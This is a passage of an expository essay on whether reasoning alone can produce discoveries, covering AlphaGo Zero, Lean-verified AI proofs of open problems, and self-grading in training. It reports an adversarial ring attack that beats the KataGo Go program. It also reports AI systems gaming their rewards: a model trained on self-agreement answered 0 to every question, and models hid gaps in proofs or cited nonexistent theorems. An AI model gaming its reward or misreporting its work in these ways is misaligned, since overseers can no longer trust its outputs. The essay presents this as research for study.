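Some researchers have tried to count cases instead of relying on anecdotes. *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions* (Rickard, 2022) quotes a talk in which the physicist Freeman Dyson counted seven revolutions in 500 years that began with new concepts, associated with Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein, Freud and quantum mechanics. He counted about twenty that began with new tools, including Galileo's use of the telescope. He thought Thomas Kuhn had misled a generation of historians by writing almost entirely about concepts. Dyson did not list all twenty, so his ratio is an informed impression.

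Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, made a more systematic attempt. Alexander Krauss, who studies how science works, collected 761 major discoveries. They comprise all 533 that won Nobel Prizes in science, including economics, between 1901 and 2022, and another 228 from seven books that list the greatest scientists or discoveries. He classified each one by what its main publication described:

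| Feature | Rule for counting it | Share of discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The work collected observational data | 94% |
| Hypothesis testing | The work proposed an explanation and assessed it | 81% |
| Experiment | The researchers ran an experiment | 75% |
| All three | | 71% |
| Neither observation nor experiment | | 6% |

The 6 per cent includes Roger Penrose's mathematical proof about black holes and the Nash equilibrium in game theory. These figures describe what was in a publication, not where the idea came from or which part of the work was hardest, so they don't establish that pure thought rarely produces a major discovery. Krauss counts the structure of DNA as a discovery made by observation without experiment. The observations were Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images, but James Watson and Francis Crick still had to work out which structure would produce them. A faster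 reasoner might have done that sooner, but Krauss would still have classified the discovery the same way.

The 6 per cent is also an unreliable guide to how much people can discover by thought without data. Penrose's proof starts from general relativity, which rests on the measurements described earlier, and he received his Nobel Prize in 2020, after astronomers had found strong evidence that black holes exist. The useful figure for judging what a reasoner could do with no new observations would be the share of discoveries that someone could have made from data already on record, but nobody seems to have counted it.

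Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, finds that 149 of the 533 Nobel-winning discoveries were new methods or tools. Krauss also identifies the ten tools that researchers used most often to make later prize-winning discoveries, including the electron microscope, the laser, the particle accelerator and modern statistics. The inventors of these ten tools were mostly trying to overcome the limits of an existing tool, not to test a grand theory. Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, makes a similar case for the origins of more than 350 scientific fields.

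These studies are good evidence that science needs new instruments, but they do not separate the contribution of instruments from that of reasoning. The laser relies on a process that Einstein predicted in 1917, and modern statistics is a body of reasoning. Most of the ten tools were cheap to invent. Krauss reports that Ernest Lawrence's first working accelerator cost about $25 in 1929, or less than $500 in today's money. A better reasoner could therefore speed up experimental science by designing better instruments, although someone would still have to build them and observe the results.

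### How scientists recognise progress

Nielsen argues that scientists often recognise progress before a decisive test and have no standard procedure for doing so, which makes it hard to say what good science is. For instance, experiments failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz explained this by saying that moving objects contract. Einstein dropped the ether, and most physicists came to prefer his account, although the two theories fitted the known results about equally well. Albert Michelson, whose own experiment had failed to detect the motion, believed in the ether for the rest of his life.

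Patel's main example is the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, which Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but nobody could see them do so. Astronomers first measured this shift, called stellar parallax, in 1838, generations after they had accepted that the Earth moves. Patel points out that Copernicus's version was at first neither more accurate nor simpler than Ptolemy's Earth-centred model. Nielsen's partial answer is that Newton later explained the planets, falling objects and the tides with a single theory of gravity, which made the Sun-centred theory compelling.

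This example shows that scientists need not wait for one particular test, but they still relied on other observations. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus has a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's system could not produce. In the 1720s James Bradley found a yearly shift in the stars, distinct from parallax, that the Earth's motion explains. Parallax was detected so late because it is tiny. The first measured shift was about a third of an arcsecond, nearly 200 times too small for the best astronomers to detect with the naked eye.

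Patel also describes how better measurements made a largely correct idea look worse. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that atoms of every element are built from hydrogen, so their weights should be whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight came out at 35.5. Some of his followers proposed allowing half-units, but more careful work then gave 35.46. Chlorine turned out to be a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, which chemical methods could not separate. Scientists who dropped any theory when the data moved against it would have rejected Prout's for most of a century.

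Nielsen does not think a better rule would solve the problem. In his view, scientists get stuck where their existing methods fail, because they have already used those methods wherever the methods work. He concludes that science needs many people pursuing different ideas for a long time.

### What to reward in an AI scientist

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works well for code because a computer can test it immediately. Patel doubts that it will carry over easily to science, because the results of any experiment are compatible with many theories and the deciding evidence can take decades to arrive.

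Le Verrier's career shows why it is hard to choose what to reward a model for. A model rewarded for confirmed predictions would have learned from Neptune to look for unseen planets, and would then have proposed Vulcan. A model rewarded for agreeing with established science would also have proposed Vulcan, because it kept Newton's law intact. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, worries about the second kind of reward, because automated systems that judge new ideas by their consistency with existing work will tend to reject the ones that would replace it. He considers rewarding simplicity or good analogies instead, but notes that J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" model of the atom had both and was wrong.

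One partial remedy is to score the probabilities a model gives and not only its best guess. Suppose the penalty for giving a claim probability p is (1 − p)² if the claim is true and p² if it is false. A model that gave both planets a probability of 90 per cent would be penalised 0.01 for Neptune and 0.81 for Vulcan, a total of 0.82. A model that gave each 50 per cent would total 0.50. One that gave Neptune 90 per cent but lowered Vulcan to 20 per cent after the failed eclipse searches would total only 0.05. This scoring rewards a model for revising its probabilities when the evidence warrants it, but someone still has to find out whether each claim is true, which took 48 years for the Higgs boson.

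Nielsen's advice to keep many lines of research going may be easier to follow with AI than with people. A laboratory could run thousands of copies of a model and reward some of them for developing unpopular theories, without asking anyone to risk a career. The copies could have worked out in days what astronomers should see near the Sun under each of three theories (Vulcan, a swarm of asteroids and Hall's altered law), but testing those predictions would still have meant waiting for the next eclipse.

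## Go and formal proof: superhuman results from rules alone

Nobody working on Go or formal proof has to wait for an eclipse. Fixed rules settle who has won a game and whether a proof is valid, and a computer can apply them almost at once. Developers have used this to build superhuman systems in both fields, with a loop of four steps:

1. A model proposes moves in a game or steps in a proof.
2. A search program follows up the most promising ones.
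3. The rules settle whether the result is a win or a valid proof.
4. Training makes the model more likely to propose whatever succeeded, and the loop starts again.

The loop depends on an accurate verifier at the third step. Suppose a model finds a valid proof of some theorem once in every 1,000 attempts. In 10,000 attempts it should find about ten, and the chance that it finds none is about 1 in 22,000. A perfect verifier accepts those ten and rejects the 9,990 failures. A verifier that wrongly accepted 1 per cent of the failures would pass about 100 bad proofs along with the ten good ones, and training on them would teach the model to write mostly bad proofs.

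### AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate human experts from records of their games. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which was given the rules but no human games. It learned by playing against itself, and its only feedback was whether it had won or lost.

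AlphaGo Zero's neural network took a board position, gave a probability for each possible move and estimated who would win. Before each move, a search tried about 1,600 continuations, focusing on moves that the network favoured or that had turned out well so far. The search usually found better moves than the network's first guess, so training adjusted the network to favour the search's preferred moves. Training also adjusted it to predict each game's winner, as determined by the rules. These changes improved the network, which in turn improved later searches.

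The program began by playing at random. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. It had rediscovered opening sequences that people had developed over centuries, and it later played others more often. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted experts' moves better but played worse.

Everything AlphaGo Zero learned follows from rules that fit on a page, so no new observation could have added information about Go. It only needed enough computing power to work out the rules' consequences.

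### The weakness that self-play missed

KataGo is a free Go program that learned in much the same way and plays better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that researchers trained solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 90 per cent of its games against KataGo, even though it is weak enough for ordinary amateurs to beat. Its main trick is to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The trick worked even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers learned to do it by hand and beat several superhuman programs.

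Self-play had not exposed the weakness because both players were copies of the same program. KataGo could learn that such rings are in danger only by losing games in which its opponent attacked them. A copy that also rated the rings as safe was unlikely to attack them, so hardly any such games took place, although the rules would have scored them correctly.

KataGo's developer then added positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the ring attack still won 65 per cent of games against the retrained program. After a further round of training, another version of the attack won 56 per cent, even when KataGo searched much more before each move. People find these positions easy to handle.

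The rules of Go determine who won a particular game, but not whether a way of playing would beat every possible opponent. Checking that directly would involve some 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. A mathematical proof, however, can cover infinitely many cases at once. For example, a valid proof that there are infinitely many primes guarantees that no finite list contains them all. Checking a proof therefore gives a much stronger guarantee than checking who won a game.

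### How Lean turns a proof into a reward

A proof in Lean starts with a formal statement as its first goal, such as "if a and b are even, then a + b is even". One step replaces a with 2m and b with 2n, which leaves the goal of showing that 2m + 2n is twice some whole number. The next step supplies the number m + n, and simple algebra finishes the proof. When no goals remain, Lean's small core program, the kernel, rechecks the whole proof. A training program can then give a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. The program also has to reject any proof that uses the command "sorry", which lets people skip a step they mean to fill in later.

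This reward is harder to learn from than the reward in Go. Somebody wins every game of Go, so even two players moving at random produce examples of winning. Random proof steps almost never prove a hard theorem, which would leave a system nothing to train on. A system that learns to prove theorems therefore needs a large supply of problems, including enough easy ones for it to get started.

DeepMind created training problems for AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, by using a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into tens of millions of Lean statements. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but that mattered little for training because AlphaProof could still practice on a mistranslated problem. It searched for a proof or disproof of each statement and trained on the ones that Lean accepted.

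For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants and trained on those before returning to the original. If a problem is about all whole numbers, for example, a variant might cover only the even ones, or add an assumption that makes the proof easier. AlphaProof earned rewards for solving the variants, so it could learn from them while the original was still too hard to solve.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Another DeepMind program solved a fourth, for a combined 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Some problems took AlphaProof up to three days, while contestants had nine hours for all six. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, because a mistranslation would have meant solving the wrong problem.

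### From contest problems to open problems

AlphaProof Nexus, a later DeepMind system, works on unsolved problems. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) describe how a general language model writes part of a proof, receives Lean's error messages and tries again. If it runs out of turns, it leaves notes for the next attempt. They ran the system on 353 open problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, and it solved nine for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

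One of the nine shows why mathematicians want a proof even when every example tested agrees. Let A be the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 when written in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on), and let B be the same for base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). Every number from 0 to 61 is the sum of a number in A and a number in B, but 62 and 63 are not. A has nothing between 40 and 81 and B has nothing between 21 and 64, so the largest sum below 64 is 40 + 21 = 61.

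Such gaps appear wherever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. When the two are nearly equal, the gap just below them covers about a sixth of the numbers up to that point. The system's proof uses these near matches repeatedly to show that the proportion of numbers that are sums gets arbitrarily close to zero at some points along the number line. The question had been open since 1996.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested which parts of the system mattered. A basic version, with only the language model and Lean, solved all nine problems, though it cost more on the hardest. AlphaProof alone solved none, and the basic version also solved none when it used smaller language models. The general model's broad knowledge of mathematics seems to have mattered more than specialised training on formal proofs, as long as Lean could catch its mistakes.

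In many failed attempts, the model had moved the whole difficulty of the problem into one unproved step that restated the problem in slightly different words. In others, it relied on theorems that it called well known but that did not exist. A tired human referee might miss either fault in a long written proof, but Lean always catches them because the missing step stays on the list of unproved goals.

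Results improved quickly after that. *OEIS Open* (2026) gave the same 492 conjectures to general models in August, with a limit of $50 per conjecture, and the best model resolved 30 per cent. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, all with Lean proofs. In October the company released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of these were full solutions and another 27 per cent covered special cases. Only 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14.

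| System | Date in 2026 | Open problems tried | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | May | 353 from Erdős's collection | 9 (2.5%) |
| AlphaProof Nexus | May | 492 on number sequences | 44 (9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | August | the same 492 | 30% |
| OpenAI's model | October | about 4,000 from across mathematics | 372 (9%), including partial solutions |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because OpenAI chose major problems, while many of the number-sequence conjectures are minor. But rates like these are more informative than a list of successes, which would have the same survivorship bias as the famous predictions in physics.

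djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, avoided that bias in another way, by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them and then counting how many had fallen. By early December, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 within six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. It is also hard to explain as a knack for finding counterexamples, which are often easier to find than general proofs. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

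### The Riemann hypothesis

The best known of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s above 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. The places where it equals zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Some of these zeros, at −2, −4, −6 and so on, are easy to find. The hypothesis is that all the others lie on a single line, where the real part of s is ½.

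If so, a standard formula closely estimates how many primes there are up to any given number. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula gives 38,263 too many. The hypothesis implies that the error there can't exceed about 1.1 million, and that the limit for larger numbers grows only a little faster than their square root. Computers had already checked more than 10 trillion zeros and found every one on the line. The pattern could still have failed further on, as the one in Erdős's problem did at 62, even though a physicist would take that many cases as overwhelming evidence for a law.

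After OpenAI's October results, which included a major advance on the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof adapts a method that had already worked for a simpler counterpart of the problem. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for extending the method to ordinary whole numbers.

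The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no explanatory comments. Alpöge and Claude also drafted a version in ordinary language, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. Maier reports that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole argument. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026) ranked it as the least digested of three AI-assisted results that came out that day.

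Volunteers needed only about a day to check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in the proof after four checks:

- experts had examined the formal statement of the hypothesis
- dozens of people had compiled the code without errors
- two separate tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement
- several independently written programs had accepted every step.

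The independent programs guard against a bug in Lean's own kernel, since different teams wrote them in different programming languages and are unlikely to have made the same mistake. Two of the programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one program took 28 minutes to check the entire proof and another took just over three.

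Later that day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same result, a year earlier than planned. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that a specialist had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it and had reported them. Although this proof was shorter and readable, it was much harder to trust than the other one, which nobody understands.

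### Whether the statement means what people intended

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement means what they think it does. With the Riemann hypothesis, this was fairly easy. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians had already written the statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof. In words, it is:

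for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½.

The second condition excludes the easy zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are the values of −2(n + 1) as n counts up from 0. The third excludes 1, where ζ is infinite, because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere and Mathlib gives ζ an arbitrary one there. A reader also has to check the definition of ζ. If ζ were defined as a function that is never zero, the same statement would be true but worthless. These definitions are a tiny fraction of the length of the proof, so people can read them carefully.

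New problems are riskier, because nobody has had time to examine the formal versions. AlphaProof Nexus found unexpected proofs of two Erdős problems about the "density" of a set, which is roughly the proportion of whole numbers that belong to it. For some sets, this proportion keeps rising and falling as more numbers are counted, so density can be defined in several ways. The original wording did not specify which definition Erdős meant. The researchers changed the formal statements to use the more suitable definitions, and the system solved the problems again.

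In another case, the system solved a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, but for real-valued functions. Lean correctly accepted the proof, and only Green could have known that it answered the wrong question. He explained that the interesting case was complex-valued functions. The researchers then found a likely counterexample by numerical calculation, and the system proved that it worked.

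A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof accompanying it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 but the product equals −1. When asked to turn the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the resulting proof, which established the theorem without exposing the error in the user's argument.

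Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the flow of fluids. One estimate is stronger in the written paper than in the Lean code, and another is proved differently in the two. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't say that the paper is wrong. They argue that mathematicians who want to reuse the paper's intermediate steps can't rely on a Lean check of different ones.

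### Whether the result matters

Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the theorem is important, so it would accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same way as a proof that 1 + 1 = 2. Go has a built-in aim, so a program that wins more often is a better player. Mathematics has no such measure, and a system rewarded only for the number of theorems it proved could produce large numbers of trivial ones. So far, people have mostly supplied the aim by choosing problems that other people care about. One exception is a conjecture proved by AlphaProof Nexus that came from Graffiti, a program that was already generating conjectures in the 1990s.

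Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that answers alone are not enough, because mathematics aims at understanding and people who lack it can't work out which questions to ask. This seems right about the Riemann proof as it stands, because mathematicians had long been proving theorems that assumed the hypothesis, and they hoped a proof would also explain why it holds. But Cohn's argument is about what people get from a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, points out that people could leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI as well, though he would rather they didn't.

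Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects that some would follow once mathematicians understood the ideas. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. Mathematics isn't about to be solved in the strict sense, and Go hasn't been either, as the attack on KataGo shows. Unlike a game, mathematics has no final position, because each theorem can lead to new questions.

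### Whether the result describes nature

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, by applying Newton's second law to every point in the fluid. Engineers and weather forecasters use them constantly, but nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether the speed at some point can become infinite, which mathematicians call blowup. This question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

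On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, or about a century of work for a single agent. They sent each other almost 5 million messages. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof that blowup can happen without any outside force. They also had a lot of help from AI, and their proof is also in Lean.

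No real fluid reaches an infinite speed. The September proof doesn't carry over to real fluids because the equations treat a fluid as something that can be divided forever, while real fluids are made of molecules. The proof builds the flow in infinitely many layers, each smaller than the last. Terence Tao (2026) explains that the larger motions amplify the smaller ones, which take over just before the next layer begins. If the first layer were a swirl one centimetre across and each layer were a tenth of the size of the one before, the eighth layer after the first would be smaller than a water molecule, and a swirl can't exist inside a single molecule.

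Other assumptions also fail. This version of the equations assumes that the fluid can't be compressed, which is a good approximation only when the fluid moves much more slowly than sound (about 1,500 metres per second in water). The equations also use Newton's laws, which set no maximum speed, whereas special relativity does.

So the theorem is conditional. If a fluid obeyed the equations exactly, some smooth flow would reach infinite speed. Lean can check that this conclusion follows from the equations, just as it can check both the limit of 2 and the limit of 2√2 on Bell's S, but it cannot check whether real water obeys the equations. Physicists knew from experiments that fluids consist of molecules long before anyone proved blowup. People have also learned where the equations are accurate enough to use by comparing calculations with real flows. Tao (2026) wrote a few days before OpenAI's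 announcement that the methods for computing flows are mature and their limits well understood, so a proof of blowup would not radically change how anyone models the weather.

Formal proof can still help experimental science by ruling out designs that can't work. Tsoukalas and colleagues worked with the physicist Mario Krenn and used AlphaProof Nexus to resolve several conjectures about which entangled states of particles one type of optical equipment could produce. A proof that a design can't work could save a laboratory months of trying, if the mathematical description of the equipment is correct.

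### How much human mathematics the systems started from

AlphaGo Zero needed only the rules, but nothing comparable has happened in mathematics. Alpöge's proof builds directly on Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions from over 700 contributors (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). The language models had also learned from a vast amount of human writing, including research papers. Even AlphaProof, the system closest in design to AlphaGo Zero, started from a model trained on text and code, and practised on problems people had written.

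An earlier result on the Riemann hypothesis shows how this knowledge contributes. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the figure to 67.2 per cent. An employee who isn't a mathematician had asked it to attempt the whole hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked. On a second attempt, about 60 copies of Claude worked for a day and a half and ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. They found that they could combine a recent line of research by several mathematicians with a paper Enrico Bombieri published in 2000, which nobody had done before, although all the ingredients were in print.

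OpenAI's fluid proof has a similar history. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the method of infinite layers, and by 2023 they had used it to prove blowup for a related set of equations. The remaining step was to make the outside force smooth, as the prize problem requires. OpenAI took up the problem after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a Millennium problem. They had not quite done so, but the rumours suggested that a solution was within reach, which helps in deciding where to spend several million dollars.

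Rules alone are enough to verify a superhuman proof, but nobody has shown that they are enough to find one. A system that started from the axioms might rediscover human mathematics, as AlphaGo Zero rediscovered human openings. Its task would be harder than AlphaGo Zero's, because it would have to invent its own definitions and decide which theorems were worth proving. The evidence so far doesn't show whether that would take a few years of computing or too long to be practical.

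The relevance of these results to empirical science depends on what human knowledge contributed to them. Mathematicians worked out the theorems in Mathlib by reasoning from axioms, so a machine with enough time could in principle do the same. The library saves computation but contains no observations. The records of a drug trial, however, depend on how particular patients responded, so if they were lost, no amount of computing from the rules of logic could recover them.

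## Models that grade their own work

Outside mathematics and games, developers usually have no fixed rules for checking whether an answer is right. They have nothing like the proof checker Lean for a legal opinion or a theory in biology, but they can ask a model to judge its own output, which is called self-grading. This can help even when the model's first answer is wrong, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one, and comparing many attempts removes random mistakes.

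### The generation–verification gap

Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can check in a minute that 83 × 97 works. A model that guesses badly but multiplies well could improve its answers by throwing away its wrong guesses. Researchers use the term "generation–verification gap" for the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them.

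*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap. The gap is computational when checking takes less work than solving, as with factoring 8,051. It is factual when a model recognises a fact it can't recall, like a person who picks a forgotten name from a list. It is aesthetic when a model recognises good writing it couldn't have produced.

Only the computational gap lets a model check an answer that nobody has recorded, because the answer follows from arithmetic or logic. To study the factual gap, Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right cure before they could name it, but only after training on sentences that stated it. When the researchers changed some facts and trained the models on the new versions, the models gave the new answers when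 asked but still judged the old ones correct. A factual gap can help a model recover something it has half learned, but it can't show whether an unrecorded claim about the world is true.

### What a majority vote removes

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question 101 times, and each attempt independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The expected number of right answers is 60.6, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer answers are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so it is right about 98 per cent of the time.

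This calculation holds only if the attempts are independent. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time it attempts a given question, and that answer is right for 60 per cent of questions. The majority answer from 101 attempts is then right 60 per cent of the time, no more often than a single attempt. Someone who saw 101 identical answers might wrongly take them as overwhelming evidence that the answer is right.

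Real models fall between these cases. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the vote could not identify which model was right. Repeated attempts by a single model would probably share even more mistakes.

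Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same problem in models that judge other models' answers. The average correlation between the errors of ten judges was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

If the correlation stayed at 0.21, even a million judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

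### Training on the model's own votes

Developers can also turn votes into a reward by treating the model's most common answer as correct and training it to give that answer more often. Mehrish and Vascon (2026) found in *CoRE* that this training raised scores by an average of 20.4 percentage points across seven models and five benchmarks, without using any known answers.

One explanation is that such training makes a model more consistent without teaching it anything new. A model that gives the right answer in 60 per cent of attempts learns to give it nearly every time, but one that usually gives a wrong answer learns to repeat the wrong answer. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested several rewards based on a model's own votes or confidence. With each, performance rose at first and later collapsed. They found early signs that models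 can avoid the collapse if the reward comes from problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a small model, rewarded when its answers agreed with each other, learned to answer 0 to science questions regardless of their content. On one question, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. Because all its attempts gave 0, it received the full reward. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the majority answer is wrong far more often on harder questions, so majority voting is least reliable on the questions where a model most needs to improve.

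But greater consistency can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on their own votes also start to solve some problems they usually got wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how this can happen. Each training step combines updates from many problems, and a problem's own update accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in how the model answers it. Wrong votes mostly cancel out when they push the model in unrelated directions, while right votes push it in a common direction. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the training step still made right answers more likely on 82 per cent of them.

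Wilson and colleagues then corrupted some of the true answers. Reversing up to 30 per cent of the marks at random did not change the direction of training, but reversing the same share by a rule based on response length sent training in the wrong direction, because the errors no longer cancelled. Even without such interference, training on true answers produced better models in the end than training on votes. The models were small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

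Slips in arithmetic are scattered in this way, but a false theory causes systematic errors. A model that applied Aristotle's rule would make the same kind of mistake on every question about falling bodies, and training on its own votes would reinforce the rule.

### Repeated self-criticism

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers and rank verifiers from most to least reliable:

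1. proof checkers and other formal verifiers
2. tests that run the output, such as trying out a computer program
3. models that act as judges
4. a model's own confidence, or its agreement with itself.

They report that systems with verifiers nearer the top of the list have shown stronger self-improvement, though they describe this as a pattern they noticed, not a measured law. For the bottom of the list, they cite *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025), in which three models revised their own answers to problems in arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. The experiment ran 144 sequences of ten rounds each, and half of them included one outside check in the third round, such as a single calculation. In the sequences without a check, "informational change" fell by 55 per cent between the first two rounds and rounds six and seven. In the others, it rose by 28 per cent immediately after the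 check.

Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the outside check got the models making progress again, but the results don't establish that. DeVilling measured informational change by how much the wording differed from one round to the next. A model that had found the right answer would also stop rewriting it, and a model that received new information would probably rewrite its answer whether or not the new version was better. A more informative result is that accuracy in arithmetic and code stayed the same or fell slightly when the models had only their own criticism to work from. But the models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were small even when released, so the experiment is weak evidence about current models.

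### Closed and open loops

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, ran a more controlled test. They picked 48 rules from a collection of 11,250, each of which generates a string of 0s and 1s. A program saw the first eight digits of a string and had 14 rounds to work out the rule. Eight digits can form only 256 patterns, so each pattern fits about 44 of the rules on average. The researchers compared three ways of adding a digit in each round:

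| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on 64 further digits | Rules identified exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own current best guess at the rule | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true digit at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true digit where the program was most uncertain | 100% | 100% |

In all three versions, the program's rule matched every digit the program had accepted, so a consistency check would not have revealed that the first version was making no progress.

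The data processing inequality implies that the program's own guesses could not add any information about the hidden rule, so the first version was bound to fail. The experiment therefore illustrates this limit more than it tests it.

Better reasoning did help when there was outside information. Choosing which digit to ask for cut the average number of rounds needed to find the rule from 7.25 to 5.04, so choosing experiments well saved about 30 per cent of them. In a separate test, the program received only 16 digits. A search through the possible rules then predicted the next 64 digits with 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 54 per cent for a small neural network trained on the same digits.

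Zenil and colleagues also calculate how much outside information a self-training system needs. A system that trains only to imitate its own output does best by staying exactly as it is. Suppose instead that each generation mixes in some outside data, and that a share α of outside data multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error left after three generations is

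1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

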